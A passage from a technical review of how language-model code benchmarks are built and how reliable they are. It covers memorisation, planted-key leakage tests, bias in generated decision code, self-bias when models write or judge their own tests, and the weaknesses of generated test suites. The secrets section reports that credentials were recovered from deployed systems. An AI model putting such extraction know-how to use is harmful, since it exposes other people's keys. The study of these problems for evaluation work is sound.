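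After this correction, the models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions almost word for word. They reproduced the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% in code that a text comparison did not flag. These rates apply only to functions with distinctive logic. They may be too low, because some of the functions had also appeared in the earlier training data, and the comparison excluded any of these that the reference model had already memorised.

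The method requires the training data and a suitable reference model. Developers of commercial models rarely provide either, so outsiders cannot measure the same rates for the most widely used code models.

### Leaked secrets

Passwords and API keys, which give a program access to a paid or private service, are among the most sensitive text that a code model can memorise. Programmers sometimes leave them in public code by mistake. An evaluator who asks a model to complete a line such as `api_key =` will often get a string in the right format, but the model may have invented it. Trying the string on the live service would show whether it is real, but might mean using somebody else's key.

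Planting known strings avoids this problem. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 keys from each of five providers, paired them with short programs that call the providers' services, and trained open models on the pairs. They then gave the models the programs without the keys. Any planted key in a response was leaked, and any other key was invented.

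A model almost certainly wouldn't guess a random string of 20 letters and digits by luck, since there are more than 10^35 possible values. But Zhao and colleagues used real keys, which might also have been in a model's original training data. Newly generated random strings could not have been in that data, and leaking them would do no harm.

Evaluators can use planted strings to measure how reliably a test detects memorised keys, but not how many real keys a commercial model has memorised. The leak rate depends on how often the evaluator repeats each string in training and how closely the prompt resembles the original code. Zhao and colleagues also report recovering credentials from three deployed systems, which demonstrates that leaks occur but does not give a rate. Reliable figures for real secrets in current commercial models are scarce.

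### Unfair decisions

Fairness tests apply a fixed rule that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's race or religion, should not change the program's decision. There is no registry to consult, but the evaluator can compare outputs without knowing the right answer, as with the consistency checks for robustness.

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, created 343 tasks about decisions such as university admissions, social benefits and job suitability. They wrote a few examples by hand, had GPT-4o generate more, and checked and corrected the results. In each prompt, the model under test gets a list of a person's attributes, some relevant and some protected, and must complete a function that makes the decision.

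In one example, the task is to write a function that decides whether a person is suitable to be a journalist. A biased response accepts people with a journalism degree unless they are transgender. The test creates several applicants who are identical except for gender, runs the function on each and flags any difference in the results. The applicants need a journalism degree, because otherwise the function would reject them all and the bias would not show.

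The metric, called the Code Bias Score, is the number of programs with at least one such difference divided by the number of programs that run. The scores ranged from 28.34% for CodeLlama 70B to 60.58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Claude 3 Haiku at 36.33%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

The scores also depend on temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. Rabbi and colleagues tested models at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.2, and the model that looked fairest at one was among the worst at the other. Lowering the temperature raised CodeLlama's score from 28.50% to 65.19% and reduced the score of codechat-bison, a Google model, from 40.06% to 19.36%.

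The list of protected attributes is the main source of error because it includes age, education and employment status, which can be legitimate grounds for a decision. A driving licence has a minimum age, and a benefit may be only for people without a job. Someone has to decide which attributes should not matter for each task, and wrongly including one makes a reasonable program look biased. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, these three attributes had the highest bias rates, at 31% to 35%, compared with 16% to 21% for race, gender, religion and marital status. Some of the flagged programs may therefore be defensible, but the rates for race and religion are much harder to justify.

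The prompts also mention the protected attributes, which may encourage the model to use them. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that implicitly require the model to use every attribute with prompts that let it choose which to use. The functions were often biased when every attribute was required. When the model could choose, bias by sex fell significantly, and bias on other attributes fell or stayed the same. A bias rate from either kind of prompt is therefore a poor estimate of how often models write biased code in ordinary programming.

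Changing one attribute at a time can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose a program rejects applicants from certain postcodes, where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Two applicants who differ only in race get the same answer, so the program passes the test, even though it rejects far more people from that group. *FairCoder* (2025) raises this objection to the method Rabbi and colleagues use, and notes that the method also fails when a model refuses to write the function. Detecting the postcode rule would require running the program on a realistic population and comparing acceptance rates across groups.

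## Why models score higher on tests they wrote

Many generated tests have no outside source of answers like a package registry, which is the same whichever model wrote the prompt. Instead, a language model writes the questions, the expected answers or both. If the same model later takes the test, its score tends to be too high compared with other models' scores, an effect known as self-bias.

### Measuring self-bias

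A high score on a model's own test is not enough to show self-bias, because the test may be easy for every model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compared each model with a group of reference models that took the same tests:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-made test

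Suppose a model scores 80% on a test it wrote and 70% on a human-made test of the same subject, while the reference models average 60% on both. Its relative scores are 1.33 and 1.17, so its self-bias is about 0.17. If its own test had merely been easier for all the models, so that it scored 84% and the reference models averaged 72%, its relative score would have been 1.17 on both tests and its self-bias zero.

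Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, write tests of mathematics and language understanding. All seven took every test and two established human-made benchmarks. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With a bias of 0.103, a model that was average on the human-made benchmark would look about 10% better than average on the test it wrote.

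The formula measures self-bias correctly only if the human-made test is sound, but some models' training data probably included parts of that test. In the example above, a contaminated model might score 80% on the human-made test instead of 70%. Its relative score would then be 1.33 on both tests, so its measured self-bias would be zero, even though its own test still inflated its score. Yuan and colleagues found that a few models did relatively worse on most of the generated tests than on the human-made ones, which they traced to contamination.

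### Topics, wording and wrong labels

A model can gain an advantage on its own test in three ways. It may choose topics it knows well, word the questions in a style it finds easy to follow, or put mistakes in the answer key and repeat them when it takes the test. Yuan and colleagues estimated each effect separately by changing only part of a human-made test:

| Source of bias | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
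|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Human-written, then reworded by the model | Human | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Topic choice | Written by the model, then reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong labels | Human-written | The model | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |

A label is the answer marked correct in the key. Wrong labels have a large effect because they help the model that wrote them and penalise the others. Suppose a model would score 70 out of 100 with a correct key, and the reference models would average 60. The model then writes its own key and gets six labels wrong. It makes the same mistake on four of those questions when it takes the test, so it gains four points. The reference models answer three of the six correctly on average, so they lose three points. Without any change in any model's ability, the relative score rises from 70/60 (1.17) to 74/57 (1.30).

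Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the total bias of 0.103, so the effects must overlap and the percentages are only approximate.

The estimate for topic choice is the least certain. Ideally, people would have reworded the generated questions and written a new answer key, but this was impractical for so many tests, so the team used OpenAI's o3-mini. Any mistakes or habits of o3-mini could have affected the result. The other two estimates used questions and answers from the existing human-made benchmarks.

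### Writing the test and judging the answers

Some tasks have no answer key, so a model may also have to judge the responses. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text scored all three translations of it.

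Each model ranked first on the test it wrote. On its own test, Claude had an average rank of 1.12, where 1 is best. It came last on the tests written by Gemini and GPT-4.1, with average ranks of 1.56 and 1.78.

Xu and colleagues measured self-bias as the difference between the rank a model gave itself and the average rank the other two gave it. To separate the effect of writing the test from that of judging it, they also had an independent translation metric score the same kind of test:

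| Model | Places gained by writing the test | Places gained by writing and judging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Doing both jobs increased the bias for every model, but most of Claude's advantage came from judging and most of GPT-4.1's from writing.

Models probably scored higher on tests they wrote because each model's texts were repetitive in their own way. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated phrases excessively, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, their writing was more varied and the bias was at most 0.15 places in either direction.

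This study had no human ranking of the translations on the generated tests. It took the scores from the other two models as correct, so a model would look biased if those scores were too low. But this can't explain the result for every model, because each came first only on its own test and they cannot all be the best.

Newer models show the same effect. *RankJudge* (2026) tests how well 21 models judge conversations. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times, and the other models' ranks barely changed.

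Yuan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *RankJudge* did not test code. Code differs from the tasks they tested because a computer can run a response and check what it does.

### The evidence from code

Von Arx and colleagues ran the most careful check on a code benchmark. They built AutoBaxBench with GPT-5 as the main generator and three other models as secondary generators. They then built a second set of 40 scenarios with entirely different models, using Gemini 3 Pro as the main generator and Grok 4, Codestral and Llama 3.3 70B as the secondary ones.

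Each of the 14 models had a similar rank on both sets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.93 for pass@1 and 0.91 for sec_pass@1. These correlations are weak evidence against self-bias, because they can stay high even when one model's rank changes a lot. For example, if one model rose five places and five others each dropped one, the correlation would still be 0.93.

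Von Arx and colleagues therefore ran a second check. They fitted a straight line to the scores of six models that had built neither set, to predict a model's score on one set from its score on the other. A model with self-bias should score above the prediction on the set it helped to build. The team found no significant systematic self-bias.

Two features of the design could hide a bias. First, all six comparison models come from the same families as the models that built the sets. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a successor to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote reference solutions for the first set. If models score higher on tests written by models from their own family, the comparison models also benefit, and the line hides part of the effect. Second, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote tests and exploits, so looking for a pattern across all the models involved could miss an advantage that only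 these two had.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to suspect an advantage for GPT-5. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs for the human-written BaxBench scenarios, then scored them with the experts' tests and with the tests that GPT-5 had generated:

| Model | sec_pass@1, experts' tests | sec_pass@1, GPT-5's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single response | 70% | 54% |
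| GPT-5, single response | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an agent | 54% | 49% |
| GPT-5, as an agent | 59% | 57% |

For single responses, the tests GPT-5 wrote lowered Claude's score by 16 points and its own by only four. GPT-5's self-bias is 0.15 for single responses and 0.07 for agents, using the formula from Yuan and colleagues with Claude as the only reference model.

This could be because GPT-5 overlooks the same weaknesses when it writes exploits as when it writes programs. Claude's programs may also have contained more of the real weaknesses that the experts' exploits missed. False alarms are an unlikely explanation, because the manual review found only one unsound exploit among 71. GPT-5 was compared with only one other model, which isn't enough to determine the cause.

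### DeepSeek's advantage on AutoCodeBench

Chou and colleagues used only DeepSeek models to generate AutoCodeBench, so that any bias would favour a single model family. They expected DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to benefit, since V3 wrote the problems and R1 checked their quality. To offset this, they removed problems that a weaker DeepSeek model solved every time, assuming that other DeepSeek models would also solve those problems easily.

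The team tracked five models' scores on a sample of 3,600 problems as the filters removed some of them. Dividing each score by the average for all five shows which models the filters helped:

| Model | Score before filtering | Score after both filters | Relative score before | Relative score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 38.7% | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 36.2% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
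| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 31.6% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| o3 | 46.4% | 34.9% | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 22.0% | 0.85 | 0.67 |

R1's relative score rose, but those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly more, and V3's fell. The filters therefore seem to have favoured models that reason before answering, rather than DeepSeek models. Chou and colleagues conclude that their method may favour DeepSeek, but only slightly.

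The table cannot rule out a larger bias from the writing stage. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the problems before the first measurement, so any advantage from its topics or wording is present in both columns. Detecting that advantage would require a comparison with problems written by humans or another generator.

### Comparing several generators

In *DevBench*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about 600 of the 1,800 code-completion tasks. *DevBench* tested whether models were more likely to pass tasks written by a model from the same company, after allowing for differences in model, generator, language, task type and length. The effect was small and not statistically significant. The rank correlation between models' scores on any two generators' tasks was at least 0.91.

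All the generators were older than the models under test, so this result concerns bias towards models from the same family as the generator, rather than towards the generator itself. People also reviewed every task, which may have removed some patterns typical of the generators. The developers note that using several generators cannot remove patterns that all of them learned from the same public code.

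A direct test of self-bias on code comes from Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniCode*, a set of programming-contest problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote most of the set by altering existing problems, and the team had DeepSeek-R1 write another 104 for comparison. They also gave scores for four of the models on the human-written problems in LiveCodeBench:

| Model | o4-mini's problems | DeepSeek-R1's problems | LiveCodeBench |
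|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 72.5% | – |
| o4-mini | 66.9% | 70.2% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6% | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini | 55.1% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.4% | 41.3% | 53.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored five points higher on its own problems than on o4-mini's. But GPT-5, which wrote neither set, also scored almost five points higher on R1's problems, so those problems may have been easier for strong models. Five points on a set of 104 is also only about five problems. Zheng and colleagues found no significant self-bias.

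The same figures show that the formula can mislead when there are few reference models. With o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as the reference, self-bias is 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.10 for o4-mini. But o4-mini's relative score is even higher on R1's problems, where it is 0.24 above its relative score on LiveCodeBench. Since o4-mini did not write those problems, authorship cannot explain the larger gain. GPT-5's apparent advantage on its own security tests calls for the same caution because it was measured against a single reference model.

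Together, these studies suggest that self-bias is smaller for code than for translation or for judging conversations, but none is precise enough to rule out an advantage of a few points.

### Why running code removes only part of the bias

Most of the bias in the mathematics tests came from wrong labels. Wrong labels should cause less bias when the expected outputs come from running a program, as in AutoCodeGen.

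But the label can still be wrong if the program is based on a misreading of the task. In the library example, the problem text allows two readings of the grace period. The model that wrote the solution will probably read the text the same way when it takes the test, and pass. A different model may choose the other reading and fail. Running the program cannot remove this advantage, because both readings produce working code.

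The choice of tasks can bias a test even if every label is correct. Suppose there are 100 possible tasks, and two models can each solve 70 of them, including 55 that both can solve. One model writes the test, and the pipeline drops every task that this model cannot solve. This leaves the 70 tasks it can solve, so it scores 100%. The other model solves 55 of the 70 and scores 79%, although the two are equally capable.

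Real pipelines have a weaker version of this effect. AutoCodeGen's generator starts from existing code and can simplify parts that are hard for it to handle, and AutoBaxBuilder drops a scenario if none of its reference solutions passes all the tests. Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect in translation. When models had to write a reference translation along with each text, translations of those texts scored better, which suggests that the models avoided texts that were hard for them to translate.

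The translation results suggest that self-bias in code may also vary by programming language. If models write varied Python but reuse a few patterns in rarer languages such as Racket, self-bias should be larger in the rarer languages. The published analyses of AutoBaxBench, AutoCodeBench and UniCode do not report self-bias by language, so this is a guess.

### Keeping the generator out of the ranking

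The simplest remedy is to leave the generator model out of the comparison. In *RankJudge*, changing the generator greatly affected the two models that wrote the conversations but hardly affected the others. Von Arx and colleagues excluded the models that had helped build their tests from the main chart comparing generated and expert tests.

This is inconvenient when the best available generator is also one of the models people most want to compare. Using an older generator, as in *DevBench*, avoids the problem but may produce easier tasks. Related models can also share habits. Chou and colleagues point out that companies increasingly train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which makes bias harder to trace to one family.

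Self-bias matters less when the models differ greatly in ability. Xu and colleagues found that the three leading models ranked weaker open models in mostly the same order. The one exception was a Qwen model, which GPT-4.1 ranked lower than the other two did.

### Mixing topics, wording and labels

Yuan and colleagues designed a remedy for each of the three sources of bias. To broaden the topics, each generator draws on a list that combines suggestions from all of them. To vary the wording, the generators paraphrase each other's questions. To correct the labels, each generator sees the other models' answers and reasoning before it settles on a final answer. The team then pooled the questions from several generators into one test. These are the results for mathematics, from an experiment with up to 16 reference models:

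| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Exchanged paraphrases only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Cross-checked labels only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.939 |

The full method raised the correlation between the models' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-made one from 0.655 with no remedy to 0.833, averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions. It used about 30% more tokens.

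Paraphrasing a coding problem is risky because a small change in wording can change the task. If a model rewrote the library's rule as "20 cents for each day after the third", the fee for a book four days late would be 20 cents, but the tests would still require 80, so somebody would have to check each new problem text against the tests. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model may add its own habits when it rewrites another model's text. Instead of paraphrasing, they kept the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, which reduced the bias from writing the test but did not eliminate it for Gemini or GPT-4.1.

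Cross-checking raised the labels' average accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and it made Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels slightly less accurate. Other models are of limited help as checkers if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak checkers with strong ones does not make the checks independent.

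Code allows a better cross-check. For each problem in UniCode, a model writes a brute-force solution, as in AutoCode, and the pipeline keeps only the faster solutions that match it on small inputs. Zheng and colleagues found that this reduced the rate of errors shared between solutions from 18.7% to 5.2%. A brute-force solution works differently from a fast one, so the two are less likely to contain the same bug, though both can still be based on the same misreading of the problem.

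### Pooling several generators

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling. If seven models each write a seventh of the test, each has an advantage on only a seventh of the questions. With equal pooling, self-bias in mathematics fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. Increasing the number of questions on each topic from 50 to 200 did not help, and the bias stayed at about 0.021.

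The weighted version takes more questions from generators whose tests seem less biased. It starts with equal shares and calculates every model's score on the pooled test. It then compares these scores with the models' scores on each generator's own test. Generators whose tests produce scores closer to the pooled ones get a larger share, and the process repeats until the shares stop changing.

This procedure needs no human-made test, but it relies on the pooled test being close to the truth. If five of seven generators make the same mistake, the pooled test will contain it, and the other two may get less weight for disagreeing with it. The weights are also unreliable with few generators. Their correlation with the measured biases was 0.95 with seven generators but only 0.45 with three, the number that *DevBench* used.

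## Why generated tests miss faults

Pooling several generators can make a test fairer to the models being tested, but the test may still miss their mistakes. A faulty program passes if no test input triggers the fault, or if one does but the test's expected output is wrong. Generated tests often have both weaknesses, and adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less.

### Measuring a test suite's strength

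The measures that take the least computation record which parts of a program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at the program's decision points that the tests reach. Full branch coverage requires the tests to make each `if` condition true at least once and false at least once.

Full coverage can still miss a fault. The library charges nothing for a book up to three days late, but in this version of the fee function the programmer has typed `<` instead of `<=`:

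```python
def late_fee(days):
    fee = min(20 * days, 500)
    if days < 3:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

Checking that `late_fee(2)` returns 0 runs every line, and checking that `late_fee(30)` returns 500 covers the other outcome of the `if`. These two checks give full line and branch coverage, but the faulty program passes both. The mistake shows only when a book is exactly three days late, where the function returns 60 instead of 0.

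Mutation testing, which the CodeAssay team used to check its tests, is stricter. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that a suite catches. Four planted faults in the correct version of `late_fee` would give these results:

| Planted fault | Checks for 2 and 30 days | With checks for 3 and 4 days added |
|---|---|---|
| `days <= 3` becomes `days < 3` | Missed | Caught |
| `20 * days` becomes `21 * days` | Missed | Caught |
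| `fee = 0` becomes `fee = 1` | Caught | Caught |
| `500` becomes `501` | Caught | Caught |

The mutation score rises from 50% to 100%, although line and branch coverage were already complete. A perfect score is not always possible. For example, no test can catch a change from `days <= 3` to `days < 4` when days are whole numbers, because the two conditions are equivalent. Planted faults are also simpler than many real ones, since changing one symbol at a time rarely reproduces the mistakes of a programmer who has misunderstood the task.

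Two other measures use wrong programs that somebody actually wrote. The detection rate is the share of known wrong programs that a suite rejects. Verifier accuracy is the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program. If a suite rejects 39 of 40 wrong programs on each of ten problems, its detection rate is 97.5% but its verifier accuracy is zero. Verifier accuracy tends to fall as the collection of wrong programs grows, so two suites are comparable only on the same collection.

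Models now achieve high coverage easily but have much more difficulty exposing real faults. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, point out that even a small 2023 model exceeded 90% on an older benchmark of line and branch coverage, and the best models came close to 100%. They built a harder benchmark from 500 problems on the contest site Codeforces and 100,000 wrong programs submitted by competitors. In one task, a model is shown a wrong program and must write a single input that makes it fail. The best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time. Two experienced competitors succeeded 93.3% of the time on a sample of 20 problems.

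Qwen3-32B did better when it could write 20 inputs for each problem from the description alone, which together caught 95.7% of the wrong programs. With 200 wrong programs per problem, that still leaves an average of about nine undetected. The model's single inputs exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave a wrong answer but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit. Exposing a slow program usually requires a large, carefully built input.

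### What TCGBench found

Early benchmarks had few tests per problem. HumanEval averaged 7.7, and in 2023 a project called EvalPlus showed how many wrong programs passed them. EvalPlus created about 80 times as many tests by altering existing inputs and running a reference solution on them. Pass rates fell by 15% on the larger set.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give that history in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, where they also examine how well newer methods do. They built TCGBench, a collection of 1,840 recent problems from the programming-contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. Each problem comes with an average of about 37 wrong programs that competitors submitted.

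Ma and colleagues first asked three open models from DeepSeek and Qwen to write 50 complete tests for each problem, including the expected outputs. Few of these tests agreed with a correct solution, and the ones that did often detected less than 60% of the wrong programs. Verifier accuracy was generally below 10%, though it reached 11.3% on the AtCoder problems. The models' solutions also passed the models' own tests much more often than AtCoder's official tests, which suggests that a model overlooks the same cases when it writes tests as when it writes programs.

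Wrong expected outputs are a common fault in model-written tests. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had three models write tests for HumanEval problems and recorded 151 errors when they ran the tests. Of these errors, 64% were failed assertions. A failed assertion usually means that the test expected a value the correct program does not return.

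Running a correct solution to get the expected outputs, as LiveCodeBench does, removes most errors in those outputs but does not improve the inputs. Ma and colleagues used this method on the AtCoder problems, with random inputs generated by a model. With 100 tests per problem, the detection rate was 82.85% and had almost stopped rising, while verifier accuracy was 21.89%.

They also checked LiveCodeBench by taking model-written solutions that had passed its tests and submitting them to LeetCode, which has its own private tests. Those tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones. A model's LiveCodeBench score on hard problems may therefore have been well above its true success rate.

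Ma and colleagues suggest that model-generated tests are geared towards the kinds of mistakes models make. When they mapped incorrect programs by error pattern, those written by models formed tight clusters, while those written by people were widely scattered. Tests built mainly from model output missed far more human mistakes than model mistakes.

Missing typically human mistakes matters less for a benchmark that only grades models. People wrote all the wrong programs in TCGBench, so its detection rates probably understate how well the same tests would catch model errors. The LeetCode comparison does not have this problem, because models wrote the programs.

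### Learning from human solutions and mistakes

To improve the inputs, Ma and colleagues developed SAGA, a method that gives a model human work to study before it writes tests. It combines two kinds of analysis:

- **Correct solutions.** The model reads ten correct human solutions to a problem and works out which limits, special cases and boundary values they guard against. For the library fee, it might notice that every solution treats the third day separately.
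- **Corrected mistakes.** The model compares a competitor's correct solution with the same person's last wrong attempt, and looks for inputs on which the two give different results.

The model then writes short scripts that produce inputs, along with code that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's rules. A correct solution supplies the outputs. Ma and colleagues compared SAGA with other methods on 270 problems from contests held since June 2024, using 50 tests per problem:

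| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain, in which a model writes inputs and outputs | 68.31% | 11.88% |
| EvalPlus, which alters existing inputs | 71.12% | 15.15% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| SAGA, corrected mistakes only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| SAGA, both | 90.62% | 32.58% |

SAGA's verifier accuracy was nearly double that of random inputs. Part of this gain may be artificial, because SAGA was given wrong attempts that seem to come from the same pool as the wrong programs used for scoring. But the version given only correct solutions, which lacked this advantage, still achieved more than half of the gain.

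Wrong attempts seem to contain information that correct solutions lack. When Ma and colleagues removed the wrong attempts on the Codeforces problems and doubled the number of correct solutions, verifier accuracy fell from 47.08% to 38.73%.

Ma and colleagues then graded models with SAGA's tests on 101 AtCoder problems that are also in LiveCodeBench. With 40 tests per problem, SAGA's suites had a detection rate of 93.44%, compared with 78.85% for LiveCodeBench's. The models' average pass@1 fell by 9.56% in relative terms, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking. SAGA's tests were much better at catching human mistakes but lowered the models' scores only moderately, which fits the view that humans and models make different errors.

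Even with SAGA, about two-thirds of the 270 problems had at least one wrong program that passed every test.

### Why more tests stop helping

Tests from one generator tend to try the same kinds of input, so their chances of exposing a fault are not independent. Fifty checks of `late_fee` for books between 30 and 80 days late are hardly more useful than one, since the fee is 500 cents every time. If each test had an independent chance of exposing a fault, a large enough suite would catch almost everything.

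Ma and colleagues describe this with a formula from survey sampling, where researchers learn less from 50 neighbours than from 50 people chosen across a country. Let n be the number of tests and p the chance that a single test exposes the fault. Let r be the correlation between tests, which is 0 if they succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always do so together. Then:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

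detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(effective number of tests)

Take p = 0.1, r = 0.05 and n = 50. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 50 tests are worth about 14.5 independent ones. The detection rate is about 1 − 0.9^14.5, or 78%. Fifty independent tests would detect 99.5%. As the suite grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 20 here:

| Tests | Effective number | Detection rate | Detection rate if independent |
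|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 52% | 65% |
| 50 | 14.5 | 78% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| No limit | 20 | 88% | 100% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.05 therefore makes the second 50 tests worth only about five percentage points.

The formula is an approximation, because the correlation between pairs of tests does not determine how often all 50 miss a fault together. Two imaginary cases have the same p of 0.1 and the same r of 0.05, but very different detection rates:

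- **Hidden faults.** In 31% of the wrong programs, these tests can never expose the fault. In the other 69%, each test has an independent 14.5% chance of doing so. Fifty tests detect 69% of the programs.
- **Repeated tests.** Nineteen suites in 20 contain independent tests, and the twentieth contains a single test repeated 50 times. Fifty tests detect 95% of the programs on average.

The formula gives 78% in both cases. The detection rate for repeated tests exceeds the 88% ceiling, so that figure is not a true limit. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as an approximation, and the detection rates they measured on TCGBench did flatten roughly as it predicts. Hidden faults are probably the more realistic case. For example, a generator that never produces a very large input cannot expose a program whose only fault is that it is too slow, however many tests it writes.

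In the formula, a higher p or a lower r raises the detection rate. Ma and colleagues found that mixing random inputs from different models usually helped, presumably by lowering r. On the Codeforces problems, they averaged verifier accuracy over suites of increasing size, up to 50 tests. The average was 20% for DeepSeek-V3's inputs, 17% for Qwen2.5-72B's, and 26% for a mixture of the two.

### Tests written after the code

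Programmers who use a coding agent often ask for a program first and then for tests in the same conversation, so the agent writes the tests with its own code in view. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests.

Konstantinou and colleagues used five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, then dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they chose the remaining program that failed the fewest tests.

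The model that had written the faulty program then wrote tests for the task. In one condition, it continued the conversation in which it had written the program. In the other, it started a new conversation and saw only the task description. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

Tests that models wrote after writing faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote from the description alone. All five models did worse after writing the code, with drops ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Konstantinou and colleagues call this error propagation, because a mistake in the program reappears in its tests.

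The faulty `late_fee` function shows how this can happen. A model given the line `if days < 3` may identify the third day as an important boundary and generate a test for it. It then works out from the code that the function returns 60, and writes a test that expects 60. The test uses the right input to expose the fault, but it passes because its expected value comes from the faulty code.

The results fit this explanation. Konstantinou and colleagues counted how often tests triggered a fault, that is, used an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution behaved differently. Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults, yet they caught the most. The difference therefore probably comes from the expected results rather than the inputs, although the study did not directly measure whether the expected results were correct.

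Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the gap. Average line coverage was mostly between 95% and 99% and had no consistent relationship to the number of faults caught. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone. When it saw the code and had to check its own tests with a series of questions, it wrote 7,789 tests but caught fewer faults.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues asked the models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards. On average, the tests from each approach caught at least 13 percentage points fewer faults than tests from a plain request based on the description. Giving the models both the description and the code improved on the code alone by an average of only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The models seem to have relied on the code once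 it was available. Even deliberately vague descriptions produced better tests than the code did.

The study selected faults that were hard to find, so the 25% figure is not a typical detection rate. The tasks were also short, and none of the models was among the most capable of 2026. These limits do not explain the gap between the two kinds of test, because the experiment compared both on the same faulty programs. Testing first still missed three-quarters of the faults, so it is not a complete remedy.

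### Mistakes that different authors share

A second model can write the tests instead, but this helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

Engineers faced the same question decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a system uses the majority output. Some had also proposed testing critical software with little effort by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the result whenever they agreed. Both ideas assume that independently written programs rarely fail on the same input.

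Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of this assumption in the 1980s and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with a thoroughly tested reference program's.

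Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students had not discussed the project, yet when asked which parts were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

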